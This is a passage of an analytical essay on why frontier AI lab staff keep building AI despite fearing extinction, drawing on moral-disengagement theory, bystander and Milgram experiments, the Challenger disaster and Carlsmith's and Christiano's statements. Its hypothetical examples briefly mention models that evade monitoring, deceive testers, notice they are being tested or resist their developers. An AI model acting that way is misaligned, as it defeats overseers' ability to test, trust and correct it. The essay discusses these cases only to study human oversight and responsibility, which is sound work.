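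Hinton has since given a different reason for not feeling guilty. According to Sun (2025), he said that guilty regret means having known at the time that you were doing wrong, and that he hadn't been very aware of the risks. Ignorance is not one of Bandura's mechanisms unless it is deliberate. In the Nobel Prize interview, Hinton said he used to expect superintelligence only in the distant future, so that "we could worry about it later". That is closer to Bandura's mechanism of disregarding the consequences, though it may have been his honest forecast.

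Elon Musk also displaced responsibility while still building AI. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him from June 2025. He said he had dragged his feet on AI because he didn't want to "make Terminator real". He said he then realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not", and preferred being a participant to being a spectator. He also said that even if AI turned out badly, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." This last remark fits none of the eight, because in it Musk did not say that building AI was right or harmless, or that someone else was to blame.

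Diffusion of responsibility is harder to find in public statements, perhaps because journalists mostly quote leaders, who can't easily claim to be just one contributor among many. Bengio's recollection that he left the problem for others to fix comes close.

Moral justification and advantageous comparison often occur together. The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website reports that when parents ask AI researchers why they are doing this work, the researchers answer that China will otherwise do it first, which would be even worse. This answer gives their work a worthy purpose, protecting the world from a worse developer, and makes their own lab look better by comparison. The website suggests that the reason came after the decision, because nobody gave it when OpenAI began. That is some reason for suspicion, but a weak one, because many of the researchers who now give this answer were not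 at OpenAI in 2015, and China's AI industry is far stronger than it was then. The website also names none of the researchers.

A few prominent people have offered a much stranger justification, that being human may not matter so much. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by rewarding it), imagined AI killing everyone and asked whether it was "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". He called it rather arrogant to think that our form should last for ever. Larry Page, who co-founded Google, reportedly accused Musk of favouring humans over digital life. Neither man described the victims as less than human, so this differs from dehumanisation. If they sincerely hold this view, their moral standards are unusual, and they don't need to suspend those standards to justify the risk.

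Disregarding consequences is, almost by definition, a poor description of someone who announces that the consequence could be extinction. The nearest case is a remark by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25%, then pointed out that this left a 75 to 90% chance of everything going fine. He concealed nothing and his arithmetic was correct, but restating a danger as a chance of success makes the danger easier to overlook.

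Whether a term counts as a euphemism is a matter of judgement. "p(doom)" is a lighthearted name for the probability that everyone dies, and "capabilities work" is too generic to convey any danger. But people who want to shut the labs down use these terms too, so we can infer little about anyone's conscience from them. Hubinger, by contrast, uses the blunt phrase "kill all humans".

Blaming the victim doesn't fit at all, because the victims would be everyone, including the researchers' own children, and nobody claims they would have brought the harm on themselves. AI developers do sometimes disparage their critics, but that isn't the same as blaming victims for the harm they suffer.

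### Accepting an argument without feeling it

A researcher who morally disengages has a reason ready when people ask why she does her job, but with psychological compartmentalisation she wouldn't need one. She might explain carefully over dinner why she puts the risk at 10%, then spend Monday working out why a training run keeps crashing, and not think about the 10% until the next such conversation. If Bandura is right that self-blame has to be triggered, a person who keeps the two subjects apart may never blame herself.

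*Making Sense of the Death Race* suggests that something like this is common in AI. It suggests that many executives acknowledge the danger in public and to themselves, but don't actually expect it to happen to them. Its main example is Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably end the world but "in the meantime, there will be great companies". It describes the lack of grief or horror in this remark as a "missing mood", a phrase borrowed from the economist Bryan Caplan. It also quotes an earlier essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had noticed that people who would never hurt a child could discuss human extinction calmly, as if it belonged to a "separate magisterium", a realm with its own rules. Robert Jay Lifton and Eric Markusen described comparable divisions in the minds of nuclear weapons scientists.

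But a missing mood is weak evidence. Altman may have been joking. Surgeons stay calm about death because panicking would make them worse at their jobs, and people who are frightened in private often sound unemotional in public. Saving for a pension is weak evidence too, since a researcher who puts the risk at 10% still thinks she has a 90% chance of needing it.

A whole profession can also get used to a risk without anyone compartmentalising it. The same paper describes anaesthetists, who for more than two decades lost between 1 and 10 of every 10,000 patients. They studied the problem at length but came to see the death rate as normal. Better monitoring standards in the 1980s then cut deaths about a hundredfold. AI researchers who swap risk estimates over lunch might be getting used to the danger in the same way.

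Watching what a researcher does when her estimate of the risk changes would tell us more. Suppose a new model evades the lab's monitoring, and her estimate rises from 10% to 30%. If she raises this with her manager, asks to change projects, or at least argues about whether to continue, her belief is affecting her work. If she mentions the 30% at dinner but works as she did before, she is probably compartmentalising.

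### Whether any reason would count as disengagement

One objection to Bandura's scheme is that a hostile observer can apply it to any reason a researcher gives. The observer can call it moral justification when she says her work will cure diseases, advantageous comparison when she says another lab is worse, and displacement of responsibility when she says the decision belongs to the board. Yet each of these claims could be true and a good reason for what she does.

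Dahl and Waltzer made this case in *Moral Disengagement as a Psychological Construct* (2018), a review of Bandura's last book on the subject. They argued that people often break one moral principle because another matters more, as when someone lies to save a life, and that this isn't switching morality off. On one questionnaire, agreeing that it is all right to fight to protect your friends counts as a sign of moral disengagement. Dahl and Waltzer suggest that, by this standard, someone who approves of the D-Day landings must first have silenced her conscience, which is hard to believe.

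They also argued that the diagnosis depends on the psychologist's own moral views. Bandura accused a German minister of lending moral legitimacy to something harmful when she was delighted by rising birth rates, because he thought overpopulation was a grave problem. Someone who shares her view of birth rates would see no moral disengagement in her reaction. Similarly, people who already think frontier AI is monstrous will find disengagement in every defence of it, where those who think it will save millions of lives will find very little.

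Even a large body of statements doesn't solve this problem. *Moral disengagement in the corporate world* (2009), by Bandura and two colleagues, analysed internal documents and public statements from the tobacco, lead, vinyl chloride and silicosis-producing industries, and found that each industry used all but one of the mechanisms. The internal documents are valuable because, as Dahl and Waltzer point out, people under attack rarely admit to doubts in public. But it would help to know what the same coders would find in the documents of a harmless industry. If they found most of the mechanisms there too, the result would be better evidence about the coding than about the tobacco industry.

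Researchers have offered two main ways to save the idea. Dahl and Waltzer suggest treating supposed disengagement as a way of coping with moral conflict, without assuming that anyone has turned off their conscience. When they interviewed students about cheating, nearly all said it was generally wrong and all remembered doing it. About half said they had not thought they were doing wrong at the time. Many of the others said they had wanted to help a friend, had run out of time or had needed a good mark. These students seemed to be dealing with a conflict, though they were looking back and may have made their motives sound better than they were. A lab employee who says she worries about her work but thinks it is worth doing may be coping in the same way.

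The other rescue is a narrower definition. A person counts as disengaging only if she first judges that what she is doing is wrong, and then reasons her way to thinking that it isn't wrong or isn't her responsibility. This rules out Sutton, unless he once thought human extinction was terrible, and it rules out anyone who took a lab job believing it was right and still does. Musk comes closest, since by his own account he was reluctant to build AI and then decided it was coming anyway. Even so, someone who had honestly changed his mind after watching the race speed up would tell the same story. (Musk also co-founded OpenAI in 2015, which is an odd way to drag one's feet.)

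If disengagement is selective, as Bandura claims, another check is to ask a researcher who says that somebody else would build it anyway whether a chemist may make nerve gas for the same reason. If she says no, she needs to explain why her case is different. She may have a good answer, for example that AI, unlike nerve gas, might cure people.

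## The view that large organisations leave no one feeling responsible

If a lab divides its work finely enough, a researcher's own part looks harmless. She can then keep both her fears and her moral standards without ever feeling that she is building something dangerous, so she may not need to lower her risk estimate or find an excuse for her work.

On this view, people's behaviour in a lab depends more on how the work is arranged than on their character. A lab could replace its whole staff with more scrupulous people and see much the same behaviour a year later. The best evidence comes from experiments in the 1960s and 1970s, in which psychologists changed how many people shared a task, or how they divided it, and saw ordinary people behave very differently.

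### The seizure and the smoke

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, studied why witnesses to an attack might do nothing. Their experiment was prompted by the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, which 38 neighbours had supposedly watched or heard without helping. The newspapers got much of that story wrong, as noted in a textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico.

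Each student sat alone in a room and joined a discussion of college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One young man mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and on his next turn he began to stammer, choke and beg for help. After about two minutes his microphone cut out. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not find out what anyone else was doing. Some students thought nobody else could hear the man, while others thought one or four other students could.

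| Others who could hear | Students | Went for help before he was cut off | Average time to respond | Chance that at least one person helps by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

Every student who thought she was the only listener eventually went for help, but only 62% of those in the largest group did. Darley and Latané thought that the students shared both the duty to help and the blame for not helping, and that each could assume someone else had already gone for help. Later studies have broadly supported them, though the effects were smaller when the emergency was obvious.

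The students who stayed in their rooms often asked the experimenter whether the man was all right, and many had trembling hands and sweating palms. Darley and Latané had the impression that these students had never decided against helping and were still hesitating when the experiment ended after six minutes. But nobody who had waited more than three minutes came out. A lab employee in the same state would be sincerely worried but keep working, without ever having decided to.

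Personality explained very little. Of 16 measures of the students' characters and backgrounds, only the size of the community they grew up in was related to how fast they helped, and one such result in 16 could easily be chance. The students in the larger groups also said the presence of others hadn't affected them. If people can't detect this influence on themselves, lab employees' answers about whether the size of their company affects their conscience would be weak evidence.

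The last column of the table complicates the comparison with a lab. If each of *n* bystanders helps with probability *P*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. With five bystanders and a *P* of 0.31, that chance is 84%, almost the same as with one. The man would probably have got help either way, but later with five bystanders. After 45 seconds, his chance of having been helped was about 50% with one bystander and zero with five. He needed only one person to act, whereas if a third of a lab's engineers refuse to work on a dangerous model, the other two thirds can still build it. The same hesitation could therefore do far more harm in a lab.

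In another experiment by Latané and Darley, people could see each other. Participants filled in a questionnaire while white smoke came through a vent in the wall. According to CNM, 75% of those working alone reported the smoke within four minutes. Only one of the eight groups of three did so in that time, and in five of the groups nobody ever reported it, even when smoke filled the room. In a further version, described in Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room*, the participant sat with people whom the experimenters had told to glance at the smoke, shrug and carry on writing. Nine out of ten participants stayed for the full six minutes.

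This looks like pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately share a doubt but each wrongly thinks the others don't. Each person looks at the others to judge whether the smoke is serious, sees that they look calm, and acts calm too. A new employee at a lab might do the same. She finds the latest test results alarming, but her colleagues spend lunch discussing the office move, so she concludes that people who know more than she does aren't worried.

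### Shared punishment and the side task

Unlike people who fail to report a fire, researchers who build risky AI contribute to the danger. Two experiments came closer to their situation by dividing a harmful act among several people.

In 1975, Bandura, Underwood and Fromson had people supervise a team of problem-solvers and punish poor work with electric shocks of varying strength. The shocks were fake, but the supervisors didn't know that. Some supervisors chose the strength individually, and others chose it jointly. Over ten rounds, those who shared the decision were harsher, and they were harsher still when the experimenters had described the workers in degrading terms. Supervisors who decided individually and had heard the workers described as decent people rarely made excuses for punishment and uniformly disapproved of it. Frontier labs share responsibility but don't degrade the potential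 victims, so at most they should show the milder effect of shared responsibility alone.

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale, in 1961 and 1962, are far better known, but the version most relevant to a company is not. In the basic procedure, an experimenter told the participant to read word pairs to a man in the next room and to give him a stronger shock after each mistake, up to 450 volts. The man was an actor who received no shocks, though he screamed as if he did. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, brought together the results of 21 versions, including these:

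| What the participant did | Continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Chose the strength of the shocks himself | 1 of 40 |
| Gave the shocks after two partners had refused to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Gave the shocks on the experimenter's orders | 25 of 40 |
| Gave the shocks while two partners urged him to obey | 29 of 40 |
| Read out the words while a partner gave the shocks | 37 of 40 |

In one experiment Milgram describes in *The Perils of Obedience*, participants only read out a word test while someone else gave the electric shocks. Almost all of them carried on, and they said afterwards that the responsibility belonged to the man at the switch. Milgram thought it was easy to ignore one's responsibility as "only an intermediate link in a chain of actions", and that this arrangement was typical of modern society and dangerous.

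Having a cooperative partner may account for some of the increase from 25 to 37. But partners who urged the participant on raised the figure only to 29, so the side task itself probably mattered. Haslam and colleagues also found that it mattered after allowing for the other differences between versions. They warn, however, that many participants doubted whether the shocks were real, and that the experimenter often departed from his script.

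More recent experimenters have used real shocks. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (2022), 40 participants passed an experimenter's orders to a second person, who gave the shocks. They relayed about 25 of 30 orders to shock the victim, and ten deliberately held some back to spare him. When they were free to choose, they ordered a shock on about 24 of 60 occasions. Being under orders could explain this difference as much as being an intermediary. Whether people press the button themselves seems to matter less. In *Only giving orders?* (2018), 35 people chose about 32 shocks out of 60 when they commanded someone else and 29 when they pressed the button themselves.

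### How a company produces the same effect

Bandura thought that when a company divides labour, each small task seems harmless, and people begin to think about the details of the task instead of its meaning. For example, an engineer who has spent a month making a training run 4% faster can see the improvement on a graph, but she has no similar measure of her share in a possible catastrophe.

Need-to-know secrecy then stops people from seeing how the parts of a project fit together, as it famously did in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. An AI lab might have a milder version, in which the people training a model can't see another team's worrying test results. They can honestly say they didn't know, but that is a weaker excuse if they could have asked.

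People who see only part of the work can leave the decision to their superiors, who supposedly see the whole. Bandura distinguished a sense of duty to one's superiors from a sense of accountability for the effects of one's actions, and he thought that the most useful functionaries had a strong sense of duty but felt no such accountability. An employee can be conscientious enough to stay until midnight fixing a bug and still never ask whether the model should exist. Her superiors may not ask either. Bandura quotes a US Secretary of State who told a presidential adviser during the Iran-Contra affair, "Just tell me what I need to know." Nobody weighs the danger if employees assume that their leaders have done so and the leaders ask only whether the model passed its tests.

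Standards can also slip without anyone deciding to lower them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, after studying why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers knew about a problem with the O-rings, the seals in the booster rockets. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that they added a heat-resistant putty, the shuttle kept returning safely, and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. Before Challenger's last flight, engineers warned about the cold, but they lacked the data to persuade managers that it was unsafe to fly. Perhaps the managers should have had to show that it was safe before going ahead.

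In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan writes that the engineering analysis and the successful missions had convinced people at NASA that it was safe to fly. She did not think they were knowingly gambling, and calls the process "an incremental descent into poor judgment". According to PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of her book, she also blamed knowledge that stayed in separate silos and a habit of explaining away unwelcome results.

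The same thing could happen at a lab. A model deceives its testers once in a thousand tests, so the lab adds a monitoring system and releases it, and nothing terrible happens. The next model does it five times in a thousand. The team compares that with the last model, which turned out fine, and improves the monitor. Each step is defensible, but if the danger appears only in much more capable models, a run of harmless releases is weak evidence that the next one will be harmless.

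Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick, who study business ethics, use the term "ethical fading" for when people stop noticing the moral side of a decision and see it as only technical or commercial. It differs from moral disengagement, in which people have an excuse for the moral question, because in ethical fading the question never comes up. The agenda for a release meeting might cover the model's speed, its price and how often it refuses harmless requests, but not whether releasing it is right, even though nobody has forbidden the question.

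Many companies hand that question to a safety team, and everyone else can then assume it is taken care of, as Yoshua Bengio did when he was glad that other people were studying safety. Closing the team may be no better. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes a pattern at Meta, Google and Twitter in which the company hires idealists to build safeguards, loses interest, and disbands the team in a reorganisation while announcing that its work is now everyone's responsibility. When responsibility for safety is split among five thousand employees, each is in much the same position as a student who thinks that four others can hear the seizure.

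Darley and Latané's results give some reason to doubt that specialists make everyone else relax. They told five students that the other listener was a premedical student who sometimes worked in an emergency ward, and all five still went for help quickly. But that is a small group, and one premedical student is much less reassuring than a whole department of specialists.

### One model, from data to release

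A hypothetical case shows how these mechanisms can combine. A lab builds a model more capable than any before it, and several employees think there is a small chance that people will lose control of it. Each of them could say something true about their own part in the work.

| Stage | The person's job | What they can truthfully say |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Collects text and removes instructions for making weapons | "I made the training data safer." |
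| Pretraining | Chooses the model's size and settings, and watches it learn | "Nobody knew exactly what it could do until we had trained it." |
| Infrastructure | Keeps thousands of chips running together | "My software would run a weather model just as well." |
| Evaluation | Tests for dangerous abilities | "I reported what I found, and I have no power to block a release." |
| Release | Sets the date and checks that every team has finished | "Every team had signed off before it came to me." |
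| Chief executive | Approves the launch | "I followed my experts' advice, and our rival was a month behind us." |

These statements are true but incomplete. The infrastructure engineer knows what kind of model she is running. The pretraining researcher didn't know exactly what the model would be able to do, but he was trying to make it as capable as possible.

Information also gets lost as it passes up the organisation. The evaluator finds no sign that the model would resist its developers, but the model sometimes seems to realise that she is testing it, so she doesn't trust the result. She writes four careful paragraphs about this. The release manager, who has thirty reports to get through, enters "no dangerous behaviour found" in a spreadsheet, and the chief executive sees a row of green cells. He never learns about the evaluator's doubt, even though nobody has lied to him.

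The lab could stop at several points. Stopping would be cheapest before pretraining, when the executives commit the chips and the money, but there is no model to test yet, so the case for stopping rests on forecasts. After evaluation the evidence is much better, but the company has already spent a large sum and may have promised the model to customers. Even stopping then may be too late if staff have been using the model inside the company to help build its successor. An engineer can refuse to take part at any stage, but that will usually only slow the project. The executives and the board can stop it on their own, but they work mostly from summaries, and the evaluator, who has seen the details, can only advise them.

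The chief executive has nobody above him to leave the decision to, so he displaces responsibility on to his rival. His rival can say the same about him, and both can say that governments should have set the rules. Whether or not shared work makes any of these people less responsible, many outsiders would judge them less harshly, so an employee who expects little of the blame may be right. In *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations* (2022), about 1,000 participants recommended less punishment for a person who had caused a death as part of a group than for one who had caused it alone, because they thought that each member of the group had contributed less to the death.

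### Why secrecy explains little at a frontier lab

Secrecy between teams is the least convincing part of this account. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom didn't know what they were making. Frontier labs are much smaller, and everyone who works at one knows what it is trying to build. Their employees discuss the danger in public, so presumably they also discuss it at work. Platformer reported that the 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who complained about secrecy in 2024 objected that confidentiality agreements stopped them from telling outsiders what they knew. Rosie Campbell's remark that OpenAI was becoming more siloed supports this part of the account, but it concerns only one company.

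Pluralistic ignorance about the danger itself also seems unlikely in a company where a team leader like Evan Hubinger speaks so openly, and in an industry where so many employees signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. A narrower form could persist, in which each employee knows that her colleagues are afraid but wrongly assumes that they would never support stopping.

However, openness doesn't refute the whole account. Milgram's participants kept reading out the words although they could hear the man scream, and Darley and Latané's students knew that another student was choking. People can feel less responsible because others share the act, even when they know exactly what is happening.

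It is harder to explain how a very highly paid researcher could think that her part makes no difference. Labs compete for people like Jacob Coxon because a few good pretraining researchers can noticeably improve a model. Coxon also did this work for three years, and hesitation explains that far less well than it explains the behaviour of a trembling student in a cubicle who had six minutes to decide.

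Lab employees have also shown that they can act together. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, the vast majority of the staff threatened to quit, and he was back within five days. Many had a financial motive, as their shares, according to Platformer, stood to be worth millions if the company carried on as a commercial business. But they did not each wait for someone else to object. A defender of the structural view can fairly reply that everybody could see what had happened and when, whereas the danger from AI grows gradually and there may never be a day when doing nothing is plainly wrong. But this reply makes the vagueness of the danger at least as important as the size of the company.

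So the structure of labs probably explains an infrastructure engineer's vague unease better than it explains Hubinger's decision to stay. This explanation also fits his colleague Samuel Marks's claim that senior employees tend to be more concerned, since they see more of the lab's work and have fewer people to leave the responsibility to. A better test would follow the same people as their jobs changed. If the explanation is right, a researcher who puts the risk at 10% should become more hesitant when she has to approve each release, even if her estimate stays the same. If she approves releases as readily as she used to work on them, the structure was not the reason she had felt untroubled.

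### Remedies

If people feel less responsible when they share an act, a lab could make each person's contribution easier to identify. Bandura's group-punishment experiment supports this most directly, since supervisors who decided personally were less harsh. Labs sometimes list the people who worked on a model, but a list of several hundred names gives credit more than it assigns responsibility. Labs would probably do more good by having each team leader sign a short statement of how her team's work could contribute to a disaster and what the team has done about it.

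Decisions can have named owners too. In a field study that CNM describes, the psychologist Patrick Markey's team asked in about 400 online chat groups how to look at someone's profile. An answer took 51 seconds on average when they asked whether "anyone" could tell them, and 37 seconds when they addressed one person by name. This is weak evidence, because answering took almost no effort and nobody had a reason to refuse. Still, it fits the theory of Latané and colleagues (1979) that pressure from outside a group has less effect on each member as the group gets larger. By the same reasoning, an open letter to "employees of frontier labs" should move each reader less than a letter to one person who can delay a launch.

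Naming one owner could make everyone else feel less responsible, though. Milgram's word-readers had an obvious person to blame, the man at the switch, and 37 out of 40 of them carried on. If one executive signs for each release, the evaluator may worry less about whether he read her four paragraphs. A lab could reduce this problem by letting several people each stop a release on their own, and by making each of them answer for a different matter. The evaluator, for example, could answer for whether the tests can be trusted.

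Holding people accountable for results is little use against extinction, because nobody would be left to do it, but they can be held accountable for their reasoning. In a 1999 review of experiments on accountability, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more self-critically if they know, before they make up their minds, that they will have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. People who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did. This suggests that, before pretraining starts, the chief executive should write down which results would stop a launch, and should have to explain any later change to people outside the company. That rule would also make the normalisation of deviance easier to notice, because the new model would have to meet the original standard, not just compare well with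 the last one.

Pluralistic ignorance needs a different remedy. People need to find out what their colleagues think. In Milgram's experiments, 4 of 40 participants kept giving shocks to the end after two partners had refused, compared with 25 of 40 who had no partners. A lab could survey all its employees anonymously on whether they would support delaying the next model, and show everyone the result before the executives decide.

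## The view that staying is a considered choice

Some people at frontier labs say they have thought carefully about the danger and decided that they should work there. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) is one of the most detailed accounts of such a decision. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, mostly studying how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. He was about to start work on Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave.

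Carlsmith wrote that the technology has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's entire future, that Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important role in this, and that everyone who chooses to work there should face that fact. He did not claim that his own part was too small to matter.

### How Carlsmith reached his decision

Carlsmith thinks nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He had spent much of the previous year writing up the most promising plan he could find, and it relied on either getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem for us. He does not think the medical and economic benefits currently justify the risk. He thinks the only viable defence of trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it anyway, and he would much prefer that the world stop everyone from building it. Greg Colbourn, a reader, commented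 that the essay reads as "a full justification for not working at Anthropic".

Carlsmith reasons from these beliefs to taking the job by asking separately what humanity, Anthropic and he himself should do. He thinks humanity should let no one build superintelligence until it understands far better how to do so safely. But he does not think it follows that Anthropic should shut down alone while other companies seem set on racing regardless. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a frontier company can study dangerous behaviour in the strongest models, share what it finds and argue for regulation with some authority. He is less sure of this than he would like, and he distrusts any argument that relies on Anthropic doing such things at a crippling cost to its business.

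He also thinks he could be right to work there even if Anthropic does more harm than good. He concedes that, as a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing. But a particular job can still have the opposite effect to the institution's, and he believes this is true of several safety researchers he knows, including Evan Hubinger.

He then goes through the other objections.

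| Objection | Carlsmith's answer |
|---|---|
| People can restrain AI companies better from outside | The world also needs safety research, and insiders can share evidence of danger |
| Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry about safety | This is a real cost, and he accepts it |
| He will no longer speak freely | Anthropic agreed beforehand to approve only what he writes about his work there |
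| Colleagues and money will change his views | He published his views before joining, will keep talking to outsiders and will make sure he can afford to leave |
| Joining looks like an endorsement | He says where he disagrees with the company |

He even argues that his new job may not be very important, because most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, and better instructions would not help much with those. He gives this argument some weight but concludes that the work is still worth trying.

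Carlsmith wrote that part of him was excited about the job, but another part felt heavier: "This is not a game humanity is ready to play." His essay doesn't have the "missing mood" that critics noticed in Sam Altman's remark.

### Christiano and Karnofsky

In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Paul Christiano wrote that most people could die if humanity permanently lost control of superintelligence. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He did not think the industry, OpenAI included, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He was joining because he believed OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion".

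Christiano will oversee OpenAI's work rather than do it, and he owns no shares in the company. A commenter quoted an agreement with California's attorney general that lets Christiano's committee halt the release of a model. Christiano asked readers not to treat his joining as an endorsement, and said the world should judge every AI developer by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, thinks humanity is handling the arrival of human-level AI about as badly as possible. According to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he believes a frontier company can still help by developing cheap safety measures that rivals might copy, testing policies that regulators could later require, and gathering data on what advanced AI can do. Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that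 Karnofsky sees about a 50% chance of things going well if people stay this reckless.

Lab employees who defend staying also commonly say that they can stop later, that others would build the technology anyway, that the benefits are vast, or that a rival country would win.

### The case against psychological diagnosis

Many outsiders don't accept such reasons at face value. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, imagined a future species reading the labs' warnings and finding that the people who wrote them went straight back to work. He thought it would conclude that they were delusional and "poisoned by the conviction that they had no choice". Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, told people who join a lab to save the world that they were "deluded" (Elmore, 2025, *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*). *The moral critic of the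 AI industry* recounts that she called Carlsmith a sellout and his essay "grade A cope".

Carlsmith could be right about the job even if she is right about his motives. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, discusses the suggestion that Karl Marx's theory of alienation came from a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing. It would be absurd to reject the theory for that reason. Refuting Marx requires finding a flaw in his arguments, and the same is true of refuting Carlsmith.

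Outsiders have motives too. Elmore has built an organisation on the premise that the labs must stop, so it would be awkward for her to discover that worried people inside them were doing a lot of good. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* made a similar point about pessimists in general, who also spend their time with people who agree with them, but thought it reasonable to hold lab employees to a higher standard, given what their product might do.

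It would also be odd for someone suppressing a fear to publish it. Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, notes that people in this circle have been explaining the danger for about two decades, since long before there was a valuable company to promote. Their warnings don't win them much trust either, because critics see hypocrisy or marketing, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

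The view that staying is a considered choice is a strong objection to the claim that insiders have stopped believing in the danger, but it gives little reason to doubt that they have stopped blaming themselves.

Some of the critics' best arguments are about what working at a lab achieves, not about psychology. Elmore thinks one worried recruit cannot steer a company of a thousand people that has investors to satisfy, and that lab jobs keep people from speaking out. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that one more safety researcher would not improve the odds much, even if that person resisted the pressure to conform. If these arguments are correct, many people who stay are making a mistake, however carefully they thought about it.

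### When a debunking argument works

A debunking argument tries to undermine a belief by explaining where it came from. Kahane sets it out in two premises:

1. Some process explains why the person holds the belief.
2. That process does not track the truth.

If both premises hold, the person's belief is unjustified. Kahane gives the example of a doting mother who admires whatever her son does. She would have admired the opposite just as much, so we can't learn anything about her son from her praise.

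The first premise is hard to establish because every belief has causes unrelated to its truth. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. A debunker has to show that the distorting influence prevented good reasons from making a difference to the belief. *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”* gives a simpler version of this condition, which is that the process would have led people to the belief whether or not it was true.

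In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) describes a case closer to a lab employee's. The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard in 1961. He was later disturbed to notice that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a certain distinction about language, while those from Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Similarly, two equally worried graduates might go to different places, one to Anthropic and the other to a university, and three years later each might be sure of having chosen well. Vavova thinks that discoveries like Cohen's undermine a belief when they are evidence of error, but not otherwise. If they always did, nobody could keep any beliefs about politics or religion.

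Likelihood ratios make the condition precise. Suppose an insider says that staying is right. The likelihood ratio is the probability that she would say this if staying were right, divided by the probability that she would say it if staying were not right. After hearing her, you multiply your prior odds that staying is right by that ratio.

If she would say it with probability 0.9 whether staying is right or wrong, the ratio is 0.9/0.9, or 1, and her word is no evidence. If she would say it with probability 0.9 when staying is right and 0.3 when it is wrong, the ratio is 3, and someone who started at 50% should move to 75%.

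| If staying is right, she says so with probability | If it is wrong, she says so with probability | Likelihood ratio | 50% becomes | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% | 27% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 75% | 43% |

The figures are invented, but they show that a debunker has to prove more than that money or friendship influences insiders. The insider in the middle row is quite biased, since she would defend a wrong decision more often than not, but her word is still some evidence that staying is right. Her word is worthless only in the top row, and even there it doesn't count against staying, but leaves your view of the decision unchanged.

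On the same figures, an insider's dissent can be more informative than her agreement. In the bottom row, she would say that staying is wrong with probability 0.1 if staying is right and 0.7 if it is wrong. Hearing her say so should lower someone's confidence that staying is right from 50% to about 13%, a larger shift than the rise to 75% when she says it is right.

People who conclude that staying is wrong tend to leave, so nearly everyone still at a lab will defend staying, whether or not it is right. Asking current employees therefore pushes the ratio towards 1, even if each of them reasoned perfectly. It would be better to ask everyone who joined in a given year, including those who have left. A hundred defenders also provide less than a hundred times as much evidence as one if they all heard the argument from each other.

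An insider's motives affect how much weight to give her word, but they stop mattering to the extent that other people can check her arguments. Kahane thinks debunking has most force where reasons run out and people fall back on intuition. Carlsmith falls back on intuition at two important points. He imagines the AI industry with and without Anthropic and feels worse about the version without it. He also has a fairly strong intuition that people he knows are right to work at labs. A philosopher who liked those people less, or who had not just accepted a job with them, might have different intuitions.

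### Marks of a reason and marks of a rationalisation

Insiders know that a good reason can turn into a bad one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly is that the world will need them for defence against other AI. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he adds that "we must not let that become an excuse for recklessness". Carlsmith gives the example of someone who justifies the work badly by saying that other people will build it anyway, "and I want to be part of the action".

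One way to tell a considered choice from a rationalisation is to check whether the reason came before the job. Dissonance theory predicts that people's beliefs will shift after they commit themselves, so a reason someone wrote down two years before the offer is better evidence of a considered choice than one they produced in their first month. Carlsmith's fears about AI came before the job, since he had been publishing them for years. But his defence of Anthropic appeared after he had accepted the job, so the essay can't show whether his reasons for joining came before his decision. A late reason isn't always a bad one, though. Kahane distinguishes rationalisation from cases in which people look for reasons after forming a belief, find good ones and hold the belief because of them.

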